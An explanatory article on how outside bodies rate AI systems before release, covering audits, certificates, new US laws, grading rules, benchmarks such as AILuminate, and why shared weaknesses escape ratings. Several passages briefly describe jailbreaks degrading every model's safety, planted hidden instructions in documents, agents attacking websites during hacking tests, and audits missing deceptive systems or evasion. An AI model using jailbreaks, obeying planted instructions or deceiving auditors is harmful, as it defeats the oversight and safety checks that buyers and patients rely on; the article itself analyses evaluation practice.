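# Third-party ratings of AI systems before release, and why they can miss failures that many systems share

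## What an AI rating is and who issues one

Before a company releases an AI system, it may let an outside body test the system or inspect the company's safety work. If that body publishes a verdict, such as a letter grade, a score or a pass, based on stated criteria, the verdict is called a rating and the body is called a rater. Buyers, insurers and governments rely on ratings because few of them have the staff or the access to test an AI system themselves.

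Suppose a hospital group buys ten AI products for tasks such as drafting discharge letters, flagging suspicious scans and sorting referrals. A rater puts each product's chance of a serious failure at 1% a year. The group's risk manager can accept one failure, since one department can go back to paper for a week. She wants to know how likely several products are to fail at once, and she cannot work that out from the ten ratings. If the products have nothing in common, simultaneous failures are very unlikely. But if six of them use the same language model, one bad update to that model could stop all six, even if every 1% rating is correct.

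### Evaluations, audits and certificates

An evaluation is one or more tests of what a system can or will do. A tester might give the scan-reading product 5,000 scans that radiologists have already labelled and count the tumours it misses, or might have a language model try to break into a practice computer network and record how far it gets. The result is a measurement, and someone has to choose thresholds and weights to turn it into a grade.

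An audit is a check of whether an organisation or a system meets a rule. Auditors read documents, interview staff and inspect controls, and they may also run evaluations. The practice is older than modern AI. *SB 813* (2026), by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites an audit of the flight-booking program that American Airlines extended to other airlines in the 1980s. The program put American's flights at the top of every search, however long or expensive they were.

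A certificate is a rating with two values, met or not met, and usually an expiry date. The NTIA, a US federal agency for telecommunications policy, discusses certification in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024). It cites a definition of certification as an independent body's statement that a system has met criteria fixed in advance, and concludes that an independent evaluation has to come first. It distinguishes voluntary certificates, which help buyers navigate the market, from mandatory ones, which work as a licence to release a system. It considers mandatory certification for every AI system impractical, and notes the concern that licensing would protect established companies from new competitors.

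The term "rating" covers certificates, letter grades and numerical scores. It excludes evaluations without a published verdict and audit reports that only list findings. Raters can issue a preliminary rating on an early version of a system and a final one on the version that the developer releases. Journalists and legislators often use these terms more loosely, speaking of "evaluators" who "audit" models, so a claim that outsiders have audited a product could mean anything from a month of adversarial testing to a review of paperwork.

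### Companies, models and deployed systems

Ratings also differ in what they assess. The Future of Life Institute, a US think-tank concerned with risks from AI, grades companies. For its ranking of 7 July 2026, seven researchers and governance experts used public data and information from the companies to grade nine developers on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The Straits Times, in *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*, reports that Anthropic came first with a C+ and that no company got an A in any category.

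France's Mistral came last. It replied that the framework did not suit its approach of publishing open models that anyone can download and modify. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek also did not answer the institute's survey, so the graders had to judge those four largely on public material, and a low grade may partly reflect the missing answers. A developer's C+ is of limited use to the hospital group. It gives some indication of whether the company is likely to notice and admit a fault, but it does not estimate how often the letter-drafting product will include a made-up allergy.

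A model is the trained network, and many products can run on it. A deployed system is the model together with everything the seller and the buyer put around it, including instructions, filters, access to patient records, and permission to send a message without a nurse's approval. Two hospitals can run the same model with different permissions and face different risks. In a comment that NTIA quotes, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, says that checks before deployment may not capture how a system behaves once people use it in a particular setting. A good result for a model therefore does not necessarily hold for the products that companies build on it, though a fault in the model may affect all of them.

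### Who does the work

Late in 2026 the main bodies divide up roughly as follows.

| Who | What they examine | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | A company's safety practices | Letter grades |
| METR, Apollo Research and commercial evaluators | A model, often before release | A written report |
| The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart | A model, often before release | Findings for the developer and the government, some of them public |
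| Certifiers under ISO/IEC 42001 | The way an organisation manages AI | A certificate |
| Certifiers under AIUC-1 | An AI agent | A certificate |

METR, a nonprofit, dates from 2022, when Beth Barnes left OpenAI. According to TIME, she felt that a neutral third party should be developing evaluations. Apollo Research does similar work. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm". Some evaluators would rather test during training than just before release. Attacks by AI agents on business and government websites in 2026 lend some support to this view. Jefferson Public Radio notes in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that the attacks happened during tests of the agents' hacking ability, before any release decision that a rating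 could have informed.

The work is also expensive. Another evaluator told Axios that his team would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws to test responsibly whether a model can exploit them. Information about one flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments bid in the same market. Developers choose which evaluators get access to their models, and often pay them.

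Governments also have their own testing bodies. The UK has the AI Security Institute, and the US has a body that started as the AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), the US body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask which model evaluations the centre is doing, and how changes in its leadership and staff have affected its capacity and independence.

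Certifiers assess companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible for it, how staff assess risks and what records they keep. A company can hold the certificate and still sell a poor product, because the certifier has assessed its management and not the model. AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is a standard for AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as changing a record or sending an email. Of everything in the table, it is probably closest to what the hospital group needs, because the certificate covers the agent rather than the company behind it.

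Most third-party assessments of frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) produce a report rather than a grade. OpenAI describes three forms, none of them pass-or-fail: independent evaluations in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, reviews of how OpenAI measures risk, and sessions in which subject experts try the model on real tasks from their field. Some assessments have purposes other than checking a safety claim. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers, a developer may simply want a test built for a specialised field or extra help during a busy period.

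The restraint also has a scientific reason. In an early account of its practice, the UK's AI Security Institute called the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. It regarded these evaluations as snapshots of a system's capabilities and weaknesses.

A report, unlike a grade, lets the testers state which version they had, how long they had it, and what they were unable to try. But the hospital's risk manager won't read forty pages on each of ten products. Somebody, perhaps a consultant or an insurer, will reduce each report to "fine" or "not fine", and will then be doing a rater's job without published criteria.

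### What the law requires

Among the main US measures on frontier AI, only Illinois's requires developers to undergo independent audits, starting in 2028. California has so far regulated auditors without requiring developers to be audited.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, creates a class of "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency has recognised as expert in assessing AI risk (final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants must name the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must also consider whether they have competent staff and remain independent of the companies they assess. Those companies may pay the auditors market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result.

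Developers don't have to hire an auditor. Those that do get a modest legal benefit, since the audit is relevant, but not decisive, if someone later sues over harm from the system. The agency must also publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

The bill could have led to something closer to a grade. In the June draft that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, a new commission would have written two standards, one for minimum legal compliance and a harder one for systems well above the minimum. The final act has neither the commission nor the two levels. It requires a verification organisation to report every year on its methods, governance and funding, but not to publish what it found about any particular model. The criteria for recognition cover an auditor's competence and its relations with the party it assesses, but not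 what several systems might have in common.

The companion law, AB 1405, covers a wider group of auditors. The official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public registry where people can report an auditor's misconduct, and a ban from 1 January 2029 on offering, selling or conducting a "covered" audit without registration. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An evaluator who only measures how well a model hacks may well fall outside this definition. According to Mondaq, the auditor's report must include the audit's scope and limitations, fixes for any deficiency, and whether the company followed its own internal safety standards.

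California's SB 53 of 2025, a central state law for frontier developers, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi et al. (2026) explain the idea behind the law: companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. The report concludes that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

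Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September 2026, brought the timetable forward. The agency must post its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months before the statutory deadline, and the registry must open by 1 December 2027 instead of January 2029.

Illinois' SB 315 introduces annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to *United States*, a survey of the new rules by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Compliance is narrower than safety, because a developer can follow every rule and still release a model with a fault that nobody has found.

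At the federal level, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary, the Associated Press reports in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and its measures include having internal and external auditors assess safety.

Bills in Congress would go further. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, would place outside evaluators inside the laboratories. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology argues in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers cannot change what companies do "without a complementary suite of tools". None of the federal audit bills had become law by late November. Democrats won both chambers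 that month, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may move faster than Congress.

California is already trying to make independent testing of AI systems compulsory. On 16 November its Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with advice from four outside experts. The main change it proposes is to replace voluntary measures with compulsory ones. According to the Governor of California's summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. CalMatters reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that the state would also license the verification organisations, could revoke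 their licences, and would consider assigning them to developers itself.

UA.News reports in *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* that the verification organisations would turn the standards into test procedures and give state regulators their unredacted findings. A regulator with these findings for every large developer could look for faults that recur across them, which an auditor with a single client cannot do. The recommendations are not binding until the Legislature acts on them, and its members could introduce bills from 7 December 2026.

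## How test results become a grade

To grade a product, a rater decides exactly what to rate, which hazards to look for, what evidence to collect, how to score that evidence and how to combine the scores into a letter, a number or a word such as "Good". Most of these decisions require judgement, so two competent raters could run the same tests on the hospital group's letter-drafting product, get identical results and still publish different grades.

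### From a product to a grade

The rater first decides what to rate and for what intended use. For the letter-drafting product, the rater could assess the language model alone, the model with the seller's filters, or the whole product with access to patient records. The intended use could be drafts that a doctor checks, or letters that go straight to the patient.

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI tests. OECD's *AILuminate benchmark v1.0* explains that raters can apply it to a bare model or to a system with filters around the model. This choice can change the result by a full grade. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists the small model Ministral 8B as "Fair" alone and "Good" with a filter on its output. The larger Mistral Large gains a grade in the same way. A buyer who sees the "Good" grade but installs the model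 without the filter is running a system that MLCommons graded "Fair".

Next the rater chooses which hazards to test. AILuminate covers twelve, including help with violent crime, breaches of privacy, and medical or legal advice without a disclaimer. It leaves out bias because MLCommons tests one prompt and one response at a time, and believes that measuring bias requires a longer context or repeated interactions.

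Several raters may also use the same list of hazards. NVIDIA and Microsoft wrote a risk taxonomy that NVIDIA released on 1 December 2026 as part of a suite of testing tools. The taxonomy is already part of the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, a leaderboard that compares open and proprietary models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). A shared list makes results easier to compare, but if the two companies overlooked a hazard, every rater that relies on their list may overlook it too.

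The rater then collects evidence. It could give the letter-drafting product 2,000 invented patient files and compare each letter with its file. It could also ask the seller for error logs and interview the engineers who read them. Tests show directly what the product does, but only on the inputs the rater thought of. Documents and interviews can reveal whether anyone at the seller would notice a new kind of error, but they depend on what the seller discloses.

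The rater then scores each response. A letter that omits a penicillin allergy clearly fails, but one that calls a confirmed allergy a "possible sensitivity" is harder to judge, so the rater needs a written rule for such cases. Because there are thousands of responses to read, raters often use other AI models to score them, and those models' mistakes become part of the score.

Finally, the rater combines the scores and maps the result to a grade.

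### A rating agency for translation services

*Towards Composable Bias Rating of AI Services* (Srivastava and Rossi, 2018) works through all these steps in an early proposal for an independent agency that would rate AI services for bias. Its example is a startup that wants to publish its users' English posts in many languages and buys the translation from another company. The startup can't inspect the data behind the translation service, so an outsider has to test the service by feeding it text and examining the translations.

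Srivastava and Rossi define bias as a departure from a mix that the rater has declared normal. For gender, the normal mix in their experiment is half "he" and half "she". The test has two steps:

1. The rater feeds the service unbiased text, with equal numbers of "he" and "she". If the output is no longer even, the service gets the lowest grade, "biased", and the test stops.
2. If the output is still even, the rater feeds in biased text, with nine of one pronoun to one of the other. A service that passes the imbalance on gets the middle grade, "data-sensitive biased". A service that returns an even mix gets the top grade, "unbiased compensating".

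The order saves work. A rater who began with biased text would need a second test whatever the first one showed.

The top grade is an odd goal for a translation service. If a user writes nine sentences about women and one about a man, a faithful translation keeps that ratio and gets the middle grade. To get the top grade, the service would have to change what the user wrote. The scale makes more sense for software that, for example, ranks job applicants, because the buyer may want it to correct a skewed input. This is one reason to settle the intended use before choosing a scale.

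Srivastava and Rossi used Google Translate and Yandex Translate to translate short texts, such as "She is a Florist. He is a Gardener.", from English into one of eight other languages and back. For each language and service, they used three blocks of 20 texts: one with an even mix of "he" and "she", one with mostly "he", and one with mostly "she". With two translations per text, this made 1,920 translations. They compared the pronoun counts using a chi-squared test, a standard check of whether two sets of counts differ by more than chance would explain.

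| Middle language | Google | Yandex |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | Biased | Data-sensitive |
| Italian | Biased | Data-sensitive |
| Hindi | Compensating | Biased |
| Russian, Spanish, Portuguese, French, Arabic | Data-sensitive | Data-sensitive |
| Overall | Biased | Biased |

A service's overall grade is its lowest grade in any language. Google failed in two languages and Yandex in one, so both received the lowest overall grade.

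Srivastava and Rossi point out that Turkish and Hindi use a single word for "he" and "she", so a translator loses the gender when translating into either language and has to guess it when translating back. Without these two languages, Yandex's grade rises to "data-sensitive", while Google's stays at "biased" because of Italian. Yandex's overall grade therefore depended on a single language. A startup with no Hindi-speaking readers would learn more from the eight separate grades than from the overall one.

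Google's top grade for Hindi also deserves some suspicion. In one of Srivastava and Rossi's examples, translating a text into Hindi and back turned a male nurse and a female optician into a female nurse and a male optician. The text still had one "he" and one "she". Since the test counts pronouns without checking whom they refer to, a service could swap every gender in a text with equal numbers of male and female pronouns and still pass the first step.

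The two researchers call their results preliminary. They write that a definitive rating would have to cover all the languages a service supports, other kinds of text, blocks of different sizes, and more than one way of comparing the counts.

### Joining two biased services

Developers often build an application by connecting services in a chain. One service might write a caption for a photograph, and another might judge the mood of the caption. If the grades of the parts determined the grade of the whole, a rater could skip testing the whole. Srivastava and Rossi worked out when this is possible:

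| First service | Second is biased | Second is data-sensitive | Second is compensating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | Any of the three grades | Biased | Compensating |
| Data-sensitive | Biased | Data-sensitive | Compensating |
| Compensating | Biased | Data-sensitive | Compensating |

Eight of the nine combinations receive a single inferred grade for the whole. The exception is a biased service followed by another biased service.

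An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the first service changes 80% of "he"s to "she"s. Given a text with 50 of each, it returns 10 "he"s and 90 "she"s. The second service has the opposite bias and changes four in nine "she"s to "he"s. Given the same text, it would return about 72 "he"s and 28 "she"s. But given the first service's output, it returns exactly 50 of each.

The pair has now passed the first step of the test. On skewed text, with 90 of one pronoun and 10 of the other, it returns about 46 to 54 "he"s per hundred pronouns, too close to even for a small test to detect the difference. Two services that each get the lowest grade get the highest when combined. If the second service had the same fault as the first, the pair would turn the even text into 2 "he"s and 98 "she"s, a worse result than either service gives alone.

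The grade "biased" does not record the direction of the bias. If one service sends text to another and both are graded "biased", nobody can tell from the grades whether the faults will cancel out or add up. The test also stops at the first failure, so the rater may never have tried the second service on the kind of skewed text that the first will send it.

One entry in the table looks too low. By Srivastava and Rossi's definitions, a compensating service always produces an even mix, and a data-sensitive service leaves an even mix unchanged. A compensating service followed by a data-sensitive one should therefore count as compensating, but they list it as data-sensitive. If this is a mistake, it makes the rating too cautious.

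The hospital group's ten products mostly run side by side rather than in a chain, but their separate grades don't show how their faults relate either. Srivastava and Rossi also observe that a bias in either translation service carries over to the applications that developers build on it. They did not extend their scheme to cover many applications failing together because of such a bias.

### Mean, worst case or threshold

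The rule for combining scores can affect a grade as much as the scores themselves. Suppose a rater scores two letter-drafting products out of 100 on each of four hazards. One hazard is hidden instructions, which are commands that someone has planted in an incoming document, for example to make the product send a letter to the wrong address.

| | Product X | Product Y |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines and allergies correct | 96 | 80 |
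| Patient data kept private | 94 | 76 |
| Urgent findings included | 90 | 75 |
| Hidden instructions ignored | 52 | 77 |
| **Grade by the mean** | B (83) | C (77) |
| **Grade by the worst score** | F (52) | C (75) |
| **Certificate by thresholds** | Met | Not met |

The letter grades use common school bands, with A from 90, B from 80, C from 70, D from 60 and F below 60. The certificate requires at least 90 for medicines and for privacy, and at least 50 for the other two hazards. Product X rates better than the other product under the mean and the threshold rule, but much worse under the worst-case rule.

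Taking the mean lets a high score in one area make up for a low score in another. This is reasonable when the failures are similar in kind and do about the same harm, such as two sorts of typing error. It works poorly against attackers, who will target the area where the system scored 52 rather than the one where it scored 96.

The worst-case rule deals with this problem, but it becomes harsher as the list of items grows. Suppose assessors wrongly give a sound product a failing score on 5% of items, and these mistakes are independent. With four items, the chance of at least one wrong failure is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. With forty items, it is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. A rater who adds hazards to be thorough may therefore fail nearly every product, even sound ones.

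Thresholds let the rater be strict about medicines and more lenient elsewhere. But a product that scores 89 for privacy fails while one that scores 90 passes, even though the difference may be noise. Developers also have little reason to improve a score once it passes.

Grades for whole companies also depend on how much each measure counts. The Future of Life Institute's ranking of developers combines 37 indicators, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic scored 2.66 overall, a C+, and OpenAI scored 2.28. But in the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI leads in risk assessment, partly because it runs a broader set of evaluations. A buyer who mainly wants a supplier that tests its models widely might reasonably put OpenAI first.

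All three rules also produce a grade that doesn't show which item was weak. If all ten of the hospital's products scored 52 on hidden instructions and did well on everything else, the risk manager would receive ten Bs, ten Fs or ten certificates, depending on the rule. She would need the separate scores to see that one malicious document format might work against all ten.

### A grade from interviews and documents

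In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University present a scheme they designed that relies on interviews and records, whereas AILuminate relies on prompts. The scheme covers a system's life from the first business case to monitoring after launch. Assessors interview leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and members of the affected community. They also collect the system's data, source code, models and documentation, which the researchers call artefacts.

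The assessors use this material to fill in a maturity matrix, a table that describes poor and good practice. It has around forty rows, called subcategories, on subjects such as technical feasibility, data collection and guidance for users. The assessors give each row one score for process, based mainly on the interviews, and another for outcomes, based mainly on the artefacts. Each score is Lagging, Basic, Intermediate or Industry-Leading.

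In the monitoring row, for example, a team's process is Lagging if nobody has thought about how to watch the system after launch. It is Basic if the team's plan misses something critical, such as whether the data will remain available, and Intermediate if the plan covers all the critical points. The highest level also requires the team to plan regular interviews with users and affected people.

The assessors then turn the scores into an opinion on each stage of the system's life, in language that the researchers took from financial auditing:

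| What the assessors find in a stage | Opinion on the stage |
|---|---|
| A subcategory that they cannot rate for lack of access | 1: inadequate access |
| Any score of Lagging | 2: below baseline expectations |
| No score of Lagging, but at least one of Basic | 3: meets the baseline, but not shown to follow best practice |
| Every score Intermediate or higher | 4: follows best practice |

The overall opinion is the lowest opinion on any stage. Each stage's opinion also follows a worst-case rule, so one Lagging score among about eighty can limit the whole system to a 2. The researchers intended all subcategories to have equal weight, so a team that hasn't documented its modelling decisions gets the same overall opinion as a team that can't switch off a harmful model. At the other end of the scale, a system can earn a 4 without any Industry-Leading scores.

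The rules apply to a subcategory's rating "for both process and output", but it is unclear whether one low score is enough or both must be low. This could decide the grade of a team that had a good monitoring plan but never put it into practice.

Unlike the other three opinions, a 1 means that the assessors could not see enough to judge the system, which could be excellent or terrible. Putting it at the bottom gives companies a reason to share their files, but it also means that the four numbers do not rank systems by quality. A reader who treats them as a ranking will be unfair to some secretive companies.

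The framework keeps detail that a single grade would lose. Its report template includes the opinion on each stage and a chart of every subcategory score, so a risk manager could check whether several systems scored low in the same subcategory, though she might still miss a shared supplier. Three of the experts the researchers consulted said the framework needed changes for companies that use someone else's model, such as an added role for the people who integrate it. The researchers have so far tried the framework on two systems and have not collected data on the outcomes of either.

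### Grades relative to other models

The safety benchmark AILuminate is closer to a conventional exam. In mid-2026 MLCommons listed version 1.0 as available in English and French, with Chinese and Hindi in development. But TechBullion's *MLCommons Enhances AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* gave the French release as version 1.1 when MLCommons announced it at the AI Action Summit in Paris.

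Each language has 12,000 public prompts for practice and another 12,000 that MLCommons keeps private for the official test. Keeping them private makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the exact questions. A group of AI models that MLCommons has tuned for this task then classifies each response as meeting or breaking the written standard.

The share of violating responses determines the grade, mostly by comparison with a reference. MLCommons builds the reference by combining the results of the two open-weight (freely downloadable) models with fewer than 15 billion parameters that do best on the benchmark.

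| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of all responses |

Of the fifteen systems in the first English results, four got "Very Good", eight "Good", two "Fair" and one "Poor". None got "Excellent", the only grade with a fixed limit. The systems were models from about 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the results are little help to someone choosing a model today.

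Relative grades have a practical advantage. Nobody knows what rate of violating responses is acceptable for a general chatbot, but a buyer can use the fact that one model gives such responses three times as often as another. MLCommons acknowledges that a good grade means only that a system's risk is similar to or lower than that of accessible models of the day, within the hazards tested, and not that the system is free of risk.

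Grading against a reference can miss a weakness that all the models share, including the two in the reference. Suppose there are three invented systems and a reference that gives 120 violating responses to the 12,000 private prompts. Researchers then discover a way of phrasing requests that gets past every model, and MLCommons uses it to rewrite 600 prompts that the reference and all three systems had handled safely. Each of them now gives 600 more violating responses.

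| | Before | Grade | After | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 120 | | 720 | |
| System A | 40 | Very Good | 640 | Good |
| System B | 150 | Good | 750 | Good |
| System C | 400 | Poor | 1,000 | Good |

System B's rate of violating responses has risen from 1.25% to 6.25%, but its grade has not changed. System C gives two and a half times as many violating responses as before, yet its grade has risen from "Poor" to "Good". This happens because the shared weakness adds the same amount to the rates of every system and the reference, which pulls all the ratios towards 1, and a ratio of 1 is graded "Good". A more serious shared weakness pulls the ratios closer to 1 and makes the systems look more alike.

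A fixed limit would reveal a new weakness that many systems share. To be graded "Excellent", a system must have fewer than 12 violating responses out of 12,000, and no system with the weakness could come near that. Publishing the raw percentages beside the grades would also reveal it. But neither would help if the prompts didn't include the new phrasing that triggers the weakness, because then no system's count of violating responses would change.

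Real models have at least one weakness in common. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several frontier models got "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate in ordinary use, but that safety fell in every model tested when the prompts included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. According to MLCommons, none of 39 models did as well under attack as in the ordinary safety test. This does not establish that the same attacks worked on all of them, because different models may have failed under different attacks.

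The jailbreak results come from a separate benchmark, at draft version 0.5. Its main measure, the "resilience gap", is the difference between a system's ordinary result and its result under attack. Because this compares each system with itself, a fall across the whole industry would still show up. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* gives its results without the systems' names, so the draft is of limited use to buyers. MLCommons also considered the graders' error rates too high for high-stakes decisions. It planned to release version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026, but still listed the draft in the middle of that year.

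### Grading how much the auditor could verify

Finding no problems in three weeks of testing is weaker evidence of safety than finding none in two years inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade how much an auditor could verify, not how safe the system is. An audit at the highest level could conclude that a system is dangerous.

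| Level | Time | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The model from outside, in several versions, plus some internal information | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, safety documents, incident records, staff in several departments | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
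| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, with authority to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware; weaknesses common to the industry |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, including tamper-evident logs, chips and unannounced site visits | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1 the auditor largely has to take the company's word. In Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for this level, an auditor with three weeks of outside access found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats some of the company's own evaluations, which can expose a developer that published only its best results. From AAL-3 on, someone other than the audited company has to pay the auditor.

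Brundage and colleagues estimate, with a great deal of uncertainty, that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. When they wrote, in January 2026, auditors had carried out only early AAL-1 pilots. They thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if significant investment began soon.

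Reporting the level of assurance separately from the verdict solves the problem with the Carnegie Mellon scale, where a low number can mean either that the system is bad or that the evaluators lacked access to it. A buyer could read "no serious faults found, AAL-1" and know that the statement is weak. But people tend to leave out the verdict. If "AAL-3" appears in an advertisement without the auditor's conclusion, many readers will probably take it for a high safety grade.

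Giving auditors more access to one company also does little to uncover faults that nobody in the industry knows about. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit at AAL-3 could still miss undiscovered problems in open-source code and unknown weaknesses in the best available techniques for making models behave as intended. Audit teams could spend years at five developers, with access to every file, and all miss the same flaw in software that the five developers share.

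## How a rating is checked for accuracy

Suppose a rater gives the hospital group's letter-drafting product a B. The risk manager can ask four questions about that grade, and each needs its own evidence.

| What she asks | Name | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Would the same rater give it a B again? | Repeatability | Several complete repeats on the same version of the product |
| Would another rater give it a B? | Agreement between raters | Two raters who grade the same products without seeing each other's results |
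| Do the tests measure the hazard they name? | Validity | Comparison with other tests of that hazard, and with how the product behaves in use |
| Do products with better grades fail less often after release? | Predictive accuracy | Grades fixed at release, compared with failures over the following years |

A rating can pass some of these checks and fail others. A test that only counted spelling mistakes in discharge letters would give nearly the same result every time, and any two raters would agree on it, but it would not detect missing allergies.

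### Repeating the test

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a safe answer one time and an unsafe one the next. If another AI model scores the answers, its scores can vary too. In an August update on its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI says its evaluations are "subject to some variation". It also warns against comparing the results with those in most of its earlier system cards (the safety reports that developers publish with their models), because its policies, graders and datasets change over time.

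In that update, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 0.959 on difficult prompts about violent crime and GPT-5.6 Luna scores 0.957. If each score came from 1,000 prompts, the random choice of prompts would typically shift it by about 0.006 in either direction. A buyer would then have no reason to prefer Sol for its 0.002 lead.

Variation between repeats of the same test is most likely to change a system's grade when its score is near the boundary between two grades. On AILuminate's scale, if the reference system gives 120 violating responses, a system needs fewer than 60 to get "Very Good". A system that averages 60 would get "Very Good" in about half of all repeats and "Good" in the rest, even though it hadn't changed. A rater who had repeated the test could publish both grades or a range of scores.

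Repeating tests takes time, which evaluators often lack. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the nonprofit SecureBio had four business days to test the biology capabilities of OpenAI's Astra model before release. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment, and an evaluator with so little time is unlikely to run every test twice.

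### What a clean result can prove

Even a perfectly repeatable test has a limit that depends on its size. Suppose the letter-drafting product makes a serious mistake in a share *p* of letters, and a rater checks *n* letters that are independent of one another. The chance that all of them are correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians usually look for the *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

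(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate, *p*, satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. With 300 clean trials, the rater can claim a failure rate below about 1%. Claiming a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

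The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but a hospital that sends 200 letters a day has to plan for any rate the test hasn't ruled out. After 300 clean trials, the rate could still be as high as two bad letters a day, and after 3,000, as high as one every five days.

The 1% in the hospital group's ratings is harder to support because it is the chance of a serious failure per year. A rater relying only on counting would need 300 years of failure-free operation to support it, such as ten products running for thirty years each. No AI product stays unchanged for that long, so the rater must have reached the figure another way, such as by taking the error rate per letter and estimating how many errors a doctor would catch. The risk manager should ask to see those estimates, since the 1% depends on them as much as on the tests.

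The calculation also assumes that every trial adds new information. Suppose the rater wrote 30 patient histories and made ten copies of each, changing only the name and the date of birth. A product that copies a penicillin allergy correctly for one of these patients will almost certainly do the same for the other nine. If all ten copies always pass or fail together, the 300 letters amount to 30 trials, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 1%.

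Usually the copies agree only in part. A common approximation from survey statistics divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of copies in each group and *r* measures how strongly their results are correlated, from 0 to 1. With ten copies and an *r* of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so 300 letters count as about 55 independent ones and the bound is about 5.5%. If the test finds no failures, the rater can't tell whether failures cluster, so the rater has to assume a value for *r* or take one from a test that some product failed.

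The bound also covers only the kind of input the rater sampled. If all 3,000 letters were about adults, the result is weak evidence of how the system handles children's doses. It is even weaker evidence of how the system responds to an attacker, who will search for a phrasing that makes it fail.

### Comparing one rater with another

Published comparisons between AI raters are rare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, each from 0% (no evidence) to 100% (the highest standard). It says its ranking differs from those in other assessments because it scored what companies had committed to in their frameworks, while other raters also count things such as safety research and model documentation. On this view, the assessments complement one another.

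It is reasonable for rankings to measure different things, but then they can't serve as a check on each other, because two rankings that disagree may both be accurate. To check a rating properly, a second panel would apply the Future of Life Institute's own criteria to the same evidence and see whether Anthropic still got a C+.

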